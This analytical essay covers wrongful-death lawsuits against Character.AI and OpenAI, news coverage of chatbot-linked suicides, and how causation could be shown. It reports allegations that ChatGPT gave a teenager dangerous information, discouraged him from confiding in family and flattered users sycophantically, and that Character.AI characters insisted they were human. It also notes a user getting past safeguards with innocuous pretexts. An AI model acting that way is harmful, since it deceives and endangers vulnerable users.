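The claims against Google rested on its long history with Character.AI's founders. They had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing safety and fairness. According to the complaint, Google later supplied Character.AI with essential computing power, then paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license its technology and rehired the founders. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that Google had played no part in developing Character.AI's technology, but Conway did not have to resolve that dispute.

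Many people read the order as broader than it was. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) carried a headline about whether chatbots "have free speech rights", though its first sentence added "at least for now". The company's argument concerned its users' rights, and the judge allowed the company to raise them. Another report was titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* shows that Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in its design.

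That distinction will be hard to apply. Garcia complained that the characters seemed too human. Some of this came from features that are easy to call design, such as the moving dots that suggest someone is typing. But some came from the characters' words, as when they stammered or insisted that they were real people.

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. The critics have a point, since a story does not obviously stop being speech because software wrote it. But many of the older cases, including Osbourne's, concerned finished works that were the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes each reply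 for one person. The most useful caution came from Goldman, who warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026 news organisations reported that the two sides had agreed to settle. In a settlement, the plaintiff gives up the claims, usually for money, and the defendant usually admits nothing. A settlement is poor evidence either way about what caused a death, because either side may settle a strong case. A trial is expensive for the company and would put its internal documents and a bereaved mother in front of a jury. For the family, a trial takes years and they could still lose.

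No jury will now decide in this case whether Character.AI was defective, whether it contributed to the boy's death or whether Google shared the responsibility. A trial would probably have examined the full conversations and medical records, with expert witnesses on both sides. The free-speech question also remains open. A trial judge's order does not bind other judges, and FIRE notes that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal it immediately. Judges in the later lawsuits against OpenAI can read Conway's reasoning, but her court made no finding on whether a chatbot can cause a suicide.

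Some researchers have nevertheless treated causation as settled. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases, three of them suicides, in which they say chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to severe psychological harm. One of their examples, in which anxiety turns into thoughts of self-sacrifice, closely resembles the Belgian case. They used the cases to write 2,160 fictional scenarios for testing other chatbots. The tests would be just as useful if the researchers had written "allegedly" instead of "demonstrably", because a harmful pattern of replies is worth looking for whether or not it has already caused a death.

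## Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, more than four months before Megan Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI. By December 2026, the Raines' suit was one of about 33 related suits in a single California proceeding, and no jury had heard any of them.

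### What the Raines allege

The Raines filed suit in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

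The Raines base their account on months of conversations they found on Adam's phone. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about suicidal thoughts that November. At first the replies encouraged him to think positively. From January 2025, his parents say, ChatGPT also gave him dangerous information and several times discouraged him from confiding in his family, though it kept advising him to seek help.

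The Raines blame these replies on OpenAI's design decisions. They allege that the company gave GPT-4o, the model Adam used, humanlike language and a show of empathy that made users attached to it. They also say OpenAI instructed the model to assume that users meant well, which overrode a safeguard that would have sent suicidal users to crisis services. They say an automated system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and nobody at the company acted. According to Bloomberg Government, they alleged that OpenAI already blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. In October they amended the complaint to add that, before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had removed a protocol for ending such conversations.

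The Raines need OpenAI's internal records to show why the company designed ChatGPT as it did, because the logs cannot show this. They can demand those records in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the filing. It listed safeguards the company hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. In November 2025 it called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It made several arguments in court:

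- ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had had suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it.
- He had found similar information elsewhere, including on another AI service.
- He had written that he reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him.
- He had got around the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and had broken the terms of use.

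The last argument is more about blame than cause, and it is a harsh one to make about a 16-year-old in crisis. The second and third are much stronger, because they suggest that he might have died even without ChatGPT. The first helps OpenAI less than it seems to. More than 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often did what a safety team would want, but they also suggest that it detected signs of danger each time, so it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a death.

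OpenAI also asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of those who attended and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the requests despicable. Teachers and coaches might well know something about Adam's state of mind before he used a chatbot, but it is much harder to see what the memorial footage could add.

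### From one lawsuit to about 33

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project began preparing the Raine suit in the summer of 2025 and reused much of what they had learned about Character.AI, according to a petition reproduced with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). They filed the suit jointly with Edelson's firm and had left the case by mid-November. On 6 November 2025, they and the Social Media Victims Law Center, their partner in Garcia's suit, filed seven more suits against OpenAI.

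Fortune (2025) reported that the seven suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The other three were suing over their own injuries, mainly delusions that they said ChatGPT had caused. All seven suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them.

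A week later, the same lawyers asked the California courts to coordinate the seven suits with the Raines'. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, who handles their shared preparation and can still give each its own trial. The lawyers argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants, product and model version. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to avoid repeating this for each case.

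To have the cases coordinated, the lawyers had to present them as similar. Their petition described all five deaths in nearly the same sentence, as the result of harms that included "AI-related delusional disorder". This included Adam Raine's death, although Edelson PC (2026), the only firm still representing his family, describes psychological dependence and does not mention delusions. The petition also gives one man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another, and once misdates the Raine filing to 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) called the petition "a partisan presentation" before quoting its list of the dead.

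OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, which the Raines opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination in a written order on 3 February 2026 and paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, which made the oldest case wait for the newer ones. The order covers 12 suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 after the hearing, probably because it included a case that the lawyers had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

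The number of lawsuits then rose quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits at a July hearing, where plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. On 14 October, Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) filed four more with other firms. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that day, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

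| Date | Suits | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1 | The Raine filing |
| 14 November 2025 | 8 | The petition for coordination |
| 3 February 2026 | 12 | The court's written order |
| 24 July 2026 | About 24 | A report of a court hearing |
| 1 December 2026 | 33 | A local news report |

The last figure fits the earlier counts, but it comes from a news article, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), rather than from the court. Some of the plaintiffs are survivors, so the figure is not a count of deaths.

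The proceeding also does not include every suit. In August 2025, a man killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court and his estate sued in federal court, so he is the killer in the first suit and a victim in the second. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt the son's case while the state proceeding continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Other plaintiffs have made different claims. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over ChatGPT's advice about her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

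Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases, including the Raine case, which is still pending. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Early in the year, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the company's liability as an open question.

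### Lawsuits as a source of news

The New York Times published an article about Adam Raine on the day his parents sued OpenAI, so its reporter presumably knew about the case beforehand. News outlets also covered later suits on the day they were filed. On 11 June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. That evening CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered what appears to be the same case.

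This timing suits both reporters and lawyers. Reporters get a dated event, relatives willing to talk and a public document full of quotations. The lawyers get publicity, which may bring them clients and put pressure on the company. Edelson's firm boasts that its cases "don't chase the news" but break it. The same web page offers a free case review to readers who have lost someone, and explains that the firm is paid only if it wins. Its list of the firm's firsts includes the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. That claim is wrong, because Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. Elsewhere on the page the firm claims only the first such case against OpenAI, which is correct.

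A press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) shows how much of the material for a news story a press release can provide. It announced three of the October suits, including one by Charbel Habib, whose son died at 15. It included a headline quotation from the father, statements from three lawyers and links to the complaints. It also stated as fact that ChatGPT had led the boy, unprompted, into the conversations that changed his view of life, and that police had found no family or emotional cause for his death.

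Even if the police found no other cause, that is weak evidence that ChatGPT was the cause, because a teenager can hide other troubles from everyone. Six weeks later KQED interviewed Habib, who said that two philosophical terms had come up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Whether "unprompted" is accurate depends on who raised the subject, which the full logs could show but the count does not.

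OpenAI uses the press too. On the first day, its blog post gave reporters a response to print alongside the Raines' allegations. In September 2026, when Edelson brought new suits over a school shooting in Canada, the company publicly accused one of the lawyers suing it of making false claims (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). But OpenAI rarely has better material than the plaintiffs. A company that quotes a dead teenager's private messages to defend itself looks cruel, so in the first weeks the family's lawyers have picked most of the quotations that readers see.

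Lawsuits also affect which deaths become known. Relatives have to find the conversations and want to sue, and a law firm has to think it can win. Deaths that don't lead to a lawsuit mostly stay private, as do conversations that ended well.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Laura Reiley, a journalist, told the story of her daughter Sophie Rottenberg without filing a lawsuit. Her account appeared in The New York Times on 18 August 2025, eight days before the Raines sued. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) returned to the case exactly a year later.

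Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by that winter, depressed. But neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation in which ChatGPT played a therapist named Harry.

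Reiley and her husband decided not to sue. She campaigns for changes in the AI industry, so she is not a neutral witness, but she did not need her account of her daughter's death to support a legal claim. She also gave NPR the full conversation log, so its reporter could check her account against it instead of relying on extracts in a complaint.

ChatGPT had recommended the 988 helpline to Rottenberg, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a trained person who can assess the risk and get them into care. Chatbots do not connect users with such a person. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs, including ones that build up over time, and to encourage users to contact a trusted person or a professional.

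Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from telling anyone else. That is possible, since confiding in Harry may have relieved her just enough that she didn't turn to anyone else. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people stay silent because they feel they are a burden, which is why a free, nonjudgmental listener appeals to them. If that was true of Rottenberg, she was already staying silent when she turned to ChatGPT, and without it she might have told nobody.

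Her case raises the question of what a chatbot should do when a user has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts. This question is much less prominent in the Raines' complaint. The chatbot could connect the user directly to a trained person, alert a friend whom the user had named in advance, or call the emergency services. Each step makes both needed and mistaken interventions more likely. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small error rate would affect many people. Some people would also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Alerting a contact chosen in advance seems the least intrusive option, but the people most at risk may be the least willing to name one.

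### Causation and duty of care

The Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of Adam's death, because a death can legally have more than one cause. They can accept that he was already at risk and argue that ChatGPT made things worse at moments when he might have turned to his family. The logs record what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT replied and, to some extent, what he did next.

OpenAI's best reply is that the order of events in a chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI says Adam had been suicidal for years, and he had other sources of information. Some teenagers with a similar history die by suicide without ever using a chatbot. The similar suits do not help the Raines much on this point, because lawyers selected those cases for their similarity from among hundreds of millions of users. Expert witnesses will have to argue about cause in each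 case, and the lawyers who wrote the petition expected each side to try to exclude the other's experts before trial.

The families' case looks stronger on duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. Ozzy Osbourne could not know who was listening or how they felt. OpenAI had a system that scored messages for signs of self-harm, and the company could have ended a conversation at any time. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", which is close to the duty the Raines say it neglected.

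OpenAI has argued for narrow duties in other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company said it could not have known what a gunman in Florida was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Character.AI went further and argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product and that the plaintiff had identified no legal duty at all, according to the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The petition's lawyers also expected OpenAI to rely on the First Amendment, as Character.AI had.

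Another argument for a narrow duty is practical. If a company becomes liable whenever a user mentions suicide, the easiest way to protect itself is to end the conversation, which could leave someone like Rottenberg with nobody to talk to. That is a good reason not to require a chatbot to rescue every user. It is a much weaker defence of replies that discourage a boy from talking to his family, because a chatbot can avoid such replies without ending the conversation.

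The courts may also have to decide when OpenAI counts as knowing about a danger. In the suits over the Canadian shooting, Edelson's firm alleges that members of a safety team read the attacker's conversations months earlier and urged their managers to tell the police. OpenAI admits that it did not alert the police but disputes the firm's account of its internal decisions. In Adam Raine's case, his parents allege that OpenAI's software produced warnings and that no person acted on them.

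## How chatbot deaths are reported, measured against the guidelines

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyses 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric crisis linked to chatbots, many of them suicides. The three Montreal researchers recorded the evidence in each article, the cause it gave and how it worded the claim. They did not try to establish whether the articles were true.

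The researchers searched Google News, with some extra Google searches, for phrases such as "AI chatbot" or "ChatGPT" combined with words such as "suicide" or "psychosis". They looked at the first 100 results for each search and screened 214 articles. To qualify, an article had to be in English or French, come from a news organisation with editors and describe a specific case. Of the 71 articles that qualified, 48 came from American outlets and 13 from Canadian outlets. Two people coded each article and settled disagreements by discussion.

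The search covered everything since November 2022, but the articles it found all date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, probably because Google News favours recent stories. The sample therefore misses the first reports about the Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. It begins on the day bereaved parents testified to a Senate committee, and includes the weeks when lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI and Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI. It is more representative of coverage during these four busy months of litigation than of all coverage since 2023.

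### What the 71 articles contained

| What the coders recorded | Count | Share of that count | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist headline | 29 of 71 | 41% | 41% |
| Crisis resources, such as a helpline | 18 of 71 | 25% | 25% |
| An alternative explanation | 4 of 71 | 6% | 6% |
| The AI system's behaviour as the main cause | 45 of 61 | 74% | 63% |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the main evidence | 34 of 61 | 56% | 48% |
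| Police or medical records as the main evidence | 1 of 61 | 2% | 1% |
| "Alleged" as the causal wording | 33 of 61 | 54% | 46% |
| Calls for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% | 72% |
| A lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93% | 59% |

The denominators change because the coders left some entries blank, and the researchers excluded the blanks from most percentages. Ten articles have no entry for evidence or causal wording, 11 have none for regulation and 26 have none for legal action. The last column shows each share with blanks counted as "no". This makes a modest difference in most rows but a large one for lawsuits. Coders might well have left that entry blank when an article mentioned no lawsuit, so the true share could be much closer to 59% than to 93%.

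The reported share of articles that gave crisis resources, 25%, may be too low. Chung and colleagues list 23 articles as quoting no expert, but elsewhere say that 48 of 60 coded articles quoted one, which leaves only 12 that did not. The other 11 must have been blanks counted as "no". If blanks were also counted as "no" for crisis resources, the share should be 30%.

These figures are counts of articles, although the study's abstract calls some cases. A death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times. This matters most for the finding that 19 of 21 articles about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The 21 articles might describe a dozen children or only a handful. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, which may also reflect repeated coverage of a few families.

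The study also cannot show how often chatbot users come to harm, because it is based on a collection of news stories and nobody counted the users. The researchers acknowledge this, but still conclude that severe outcomes "appear rare", which may be true but is not supported by their data.

### How the coverage compares with the rules

The coverage did worst on the rule against single-cause explanations. Most of the 71 coded articles mainly blamed the chatbot's behaviour, and only four noted that something else might explain what happened. The wording was more careful. Only five articles said the chatbot "caused" the harm, while 14 said it "contributed to" the harm and 33 used "alleged". The researchers had expected many articles to use causal language that went beyond the evidence.

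Newspapers are right to call an unproven claim "alleged", and the word also protects them from being sued. But readers learn from it only that the claim about the chatbot may be false. Under the prevention guidelines, journalists should also explain that several things usually contribute to a suicide, and an article can use "alleged" in every paragraph while still presenting the chatbot as the only explanation.

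According to Poynter (2018), the Associated Press generally covers a suicide only if the person was well known or the circumstances were particularly unusual or disruptive. Most people in the chatbot cases were unknown, and the chatbot is what made their deaths unusual enough to report. This is partly why headlines mention the chatbot rather than a long history of depression.

Including a helpline or similar resource is about the easiest rule to follow, since it takes one sentence and removes nothing from the story. Even by the higher figure, only 30% of articles did so, though this is far better than the 2% in the Blue Whale sample.

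The coders labelled headlines "alarmist" if their language stressed danger, catastrophe or an imminent threat. They labelled another eight "moral panic", a category the article does not define. A moral panic is a reaction across a society, so it is hard to see how a single headline could be one. If those eight were also sensational, just over half of the headlines broke the rule.

The study did not code whether articles described a method, how prominently editors placed them or whether they quoted a person's last messages. It therefore cannot show how well journalists followed the rule on methods, which has the best evidence behind it. Twenty-eight articles were breaking news, but breaking news does not always lead the front page. The 34 articles that relied on chat logs may have quoted them at length or only summarised them.

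The missing information matters especially for teenagers. Samaritans says young people are more susceptible to contagion, and asks newsrooms not to give their deaths undue prominence, repeat their photographs or use emotive language. At least 21 of the articles were about minors. The coders found that a tragic or protective tone was most common across the whole sample. That tone is understandable when a child has died, but it is close to the emotive language Samaritans advises against.

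### Why chat logs are hard to classify

A person's last messages to a chatbot can resemble a suicide note, with a farewell, a reason or a method, so the rule against publishing notes seems to apply to them.

But unlike a suicide note, a chat log includes text written by a company's product, and families, regulators and other users have good reason to want to know what it wrote. If La Libre had treated the whole log as a suicide note, it could not have reported that a chatbot told a man his wife and children were dead. Logs also cover far more than a person's last hours, and some begin with homework questions.

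The chatbot may have written the most dangerous lines, so quoting only its side of the conversation would not solve the problem. A description of a method is as risky in a newspaper as it was in the app, and a reply that makes death sound beautiful romanticises death no matter who wrote it. Reporters can more safely describe the kind of reply, for example by writing that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous information, discouraged him from talking to his parents or continued a role-play after he mentioned suicide. Readers then know what allegedly went wrong without seeing the words.

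Describing the conversations instead of quoting them also helps with accuracy, because any short quotation from months of messages is highly selective. The extracts in Garcia's complaint make Character.AI look dangerous, while Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* describes the same exchanges as fantasy role-play that, if anything, discouraged suicide. It would be more useful to report how often the chatbot suggested help, how often it discouraged the user from seeking it, and whether this changed over time. A reporter with the full log could ask an independent clinician to read it and describe the pattern. It is harder to say whether any log can prove that a chatbot contributed to a death.

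Sometimes the most important fact comes from outside the chat log. Fortune (2025) reported that when the Raines sued, OpenAI said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. That weakness could affect anyone who talks to ChatGPT for hours, and journalists could report it without quoting Adam Raine's messages.

NPR's article about Sophie Rottenberg opened well. It put the 988 number above the story and described her poor sleep and anxiety before her conversations with ChatGPT. The headline, which used the word "agony", was less restrained.

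Reporters often have only the parts of a chat log quoted in a legal complaint. The closest situation the guidelines cover is an inquest, where Samaritans warns that police officers and paramedics may give graphic evidence without realising that reporting it could be dangerous. Lawyers pose a different risk because they choose details to persuade a court and often expect reporters to quote those details. A newsroom that leaves the worst details out of its article can still lead readers to them by linking to the complaint.

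The people who supply the documents are therefore partly responsible. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Best Practices for Medico Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media* advises these professionals not to raise the method first, because a journalist may think it important and lead the story with it. The same advice would suit lawyers who write press releases about chatbot deaths, who could describe the alleged fault and leave the method to the court papers.

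### Who has advised journalists about chatbots

The current Samaritans guidelines, published in June 2026, do not mention chatbots, although the first reports about the Belgian man appeared more than three years earlier. IASP, which wrote the international guidelines with WHO, now has a taskforce on AI. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes the taskforce's plans, which include guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies but do not mention journalists.

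The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ), an American group, has come closest. On 16 September 2025 it held a webinar on responsible reporting about chatbots, with two psychiatrists and Rebecca Ruiz, the reporter who had criticised her own earlier writing about suicide. The announcement, AHCJ's *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025), itself used the phrase "commit suicide", which guidelines advise against, and stated as fact that chatbots had supported people's plans.

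Ruiz gave more practical advice in *AI psychosis*, an interview with Blum about her article on the subject. "AI psychosis" is a media term, not a diagnosis, for delusions reported after long chatbot use. She said she had wanted readers to understand that experts do not think AI causes psychosis by itself. A psychiatrist she interviewed thought it could "supercharge" an existing vulnerability. Reporters could use a similar one-sentence explanation in stories about suicide to avoid suggesting a single cause. Ruiz also referred journalists to existing guidelines from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, on whose advisory committee she sits.

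AHCJ has also published ideas for stories about chatbots, which suggest interviewing legal experts, people who find chatbots helpful and companies that have changed their products, as well as families who have sued. Using this range of sources would make coverage less dependent on lawsuits. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *New data on suicide risks among ChatGPT users sparks online debate* advises health communicators to explain benefits and risks and to share sources of affordable care. Neither explains what to do with a chat log, and no suicide-prevention body appears to have published specific advice on quoting one.

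### Safe messaging and accountability

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, argues in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* (2026) that people in the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot. In Miers's view, journalists typically fixate on the conversations instead of asking why others missed those signs. Miers was responding to an episode of John Oliver's comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*, and objected that Oliver dwelt on methods of death, said "committed suicide" and called chatbot companies "suicide enablers".

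Chung and colleagues provide some support for this criticism. Only 12 of their 71 articles explicitly reported a history of mental illness, four implied one, and eight reported none. In another 38, it was unreported or unknown. Many articles mentioned stress in the person's life, but usually in broad terms. Only four noted another explanation, so journalists seem to have neglected what happened before the person used the chatbot.

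The claim that people in the lawsuits had shown earlier warning signs is less well supported. Miers's example is Adam Raine, who reportedly sought help before turning to ChatGPT, but one case cannot show that the same was true of dozens of others. Miers also writes that many people who die by suicide show few outward signs of distress. Signs that look obvious afterwards may have looked like ordinary teenage moodiness at the time.

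A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't clear the product either. It makes a failure of the chatbot's crisis safeguards more serious, because those safeguards exist for people already at risk. OpenAI has used Adam's history as a defence in court, and reporters who mention that history should say so. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding companies liable could leave users worse off. That position doesn't make the criticism of the press wrong, but it helps explain why Miers wants attention to move away from the chatbot.

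Another critic, in Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, notes that people looking for something to blame for suicide have moved from cyberbullying to social media, then Amazon and now AI. That pattern is a good reason to doubt simple explanations, though some of those targets may have deserved part of the blame.

The main reply to such critics is that silence protects companies. A company can study its users' conversations, while a family usually sees only one log and may not know that others have had the same experience. In Fortune (2025), lawyers and campaigners argued that companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project told the magazine that she had never seen so many people come forward. She represents some of those families and so benefits from publicity, but it is hard to see how they would have found one another without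 it.

RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide* (2025), guidance for American broadcast journalists, treats this as a conflict between "truth and accuracy" and "accountability for consequences". It warns that less coverage is not automatically safer, because people may then fail to recognise a problem. But it tells reporters to avoid theories about the cause of a suicide, which, taken literally, would stop a television station from explaining what the Raines' lawsuit is about. The WHO advice is easier to apply because it lets journalists report a possible factor.

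Reporters can follow much of the guidance without making it harder to hold a company to account. For example, they can leave out the method, describe the chat log without quoting it and give a helpline number. Deutsche Welle printed a psychologist's view that lawsuits could give companies an incentive to take more responsibility, and in the same article told readers that it reports on suicide cautiously because some coverage leads to imitation.

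Repeated coverage is much harder to reconcile with safety. Similar chat logs from ten families are stronger evidence of a defect than one family's log, which may show a freak failure, so investigative reporters want to return to the subject and connect the cases. But Samaritans advises against linking to earlier stories about suicide or implying that deaths are connected, and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Ethical reporting guidelines for media* warns that longer and more frequent coverage raises the risk of contagion. A newsroom that followed this advice strictly would treat every death as an isolated tragedy, which would serve the interests of a company with a faulty product.

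Journalists can avoid some of this by focusing later stories on the product. They can report a judge's ruling, an internal document or a test of the latest model without describing again how each person died. These stories would then link the cases by the alleged fault rather than by the age or circumstances of the people who died.

### Rewriting a headline and opening

The boy, his parents and the company in this example are invented. The first version has faults common in such stories, but it leaves out the method and the messages.

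| | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Above the story | Nothing | If you are in crisis, you can call or text 988 in the United States at any time. |
| Headline | Killer chatbot drove boy, 15, to suicide | Chatbot's safeguards failed in long conversations, parents' lawsuit says |
| Opening paragraph | A chatbot drove a happy 15-year-old to suicide, his heartbroken parents said yesterday as they released his chilling last messages. | The parents of a 15-year-old boy who died last year have sued Larkmere, which makes a chatbot he used for months. They allege that it stopped suggesting sources of help as conversations grew longer and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Larkmere denies this and says the chatbot repeatedly gave him a helpline number. The boy was already receiving treatment for depression when he began using it, his parents say, and no court has decided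 whether it contributed to his death. |

The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention advises against using the word "suicide" in a headline or opening paragraph, so the rewritten version leaves it until later. The new headline identifies an alleged fault that could affect other users. Reporters can check whether the fault exists by reading the full log or testing the app, even if nobody can establish why the boy died. Mentioning his depression gives readers another possible factor without suggesting that it explains everything. The rewritten version also drops the word "happy" because his parents' account contradicts it.

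The rewritten version is longer and duller, and fewer people would probably click on it. Someone who reads only the headline will not learn that a child died, which some editors would consider a serious omission. The foundation would also keep the story off the front page, but an editor who believes other children are in danger will want it there. An editor could compromise by putting a warning about the app on the front page and the account of the boy's death inside.

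## What would show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide

Journalists, lawyers and researchers often run together three claims about chatbots that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributed to one person's death | The full log, medical and police records, and good reason to think the person would otherwise have lived | Dozens of lawsuits allege this, and no jury has decided one |
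| Chatbots raise the risk of suicide for some users | Studies that follow users over time, or that compare people who died with similar people who did not | Tests have found dangerous replies, but the follow-up studies are missing |
| Chatbots raise the suicide rate | A rise in deaths that tracks chatbot use and has no better explanation | The US rate fell in 2024 |

Chatbots could contribute to individual suicides without raising the suicide rate. If they contributed to 500 deaths a year and prevented 500 others, the rate would stay the same, although 500 families would be right to blame a chatbot. Chatbots could also raise the rate slightly without anyone being able to say which deaths they had contributed to.

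Evidence about groups can still help with a single case. If some kind of chatbot use multiplies the risk of suicide by R, then (R − 1)/R is the share of deaths among those users that would not have happened without it. A doubled risk gives 50%, and a 10% increase gives about 9%. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a family with no other evidence would need to show that the risk had more than doubled. But the formula gives an average across those users, and a chat log may show that one of them received much worse replies than most. Nobody yet has a reliable value of R for any chatbot.

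### How many users would die anyway

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. The world's suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Among a billion people with that rate, about 89,000 would die by suicide each year, or 1,700 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it cannot have affected the 2021 rate.

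The calculation assumes that users have the same suicide risk as everyone else, which is unlikely to be exactly right. The world average includes children too young to use a chatbot, who rarely die by suicide. Men die by suicide more than twice as often as women, so the result also depends on the share of users who are men. Rates also differ widely between places. The rate is 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), and was 13.7 in the United States in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. Those two rates would give 40,000 and 137,000 deaths a year.

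It also assumes a billion different people. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's method can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. If the true number of people were 700 million, the expected number of deaths would be about 62,000.

By any of these figures, many people will use a chatbot shortly before they die, just by coincidence. Some will also have talked to it about suicide, because people who are thinking about suicide sometimes tell the chatbot they use. If only one in 20 of the 89,000 did, there would be about 4,500 logs of such conversations a year. Some logs like this are therefore to be expected, and one doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

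Coincidence can explain why a suicidal teenager had used ChatGPT, but it can't explain a reply that discouraged him from talking to his parents. Such a reply depends on how the company built the product.

The calculation also doesn't show that chatbots caused no deaths, since it starts by assuming that they have no effect. As with the same calculation for Dungeons & Dragons, a real effect could be hidden in the total. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, about 890 more users would die each year. Most deaths never lead to a lawsuit, so comparing the 33 or so lawsuits in the California proceeding with 89,000 deaths doesn't show that the danger is tiny.

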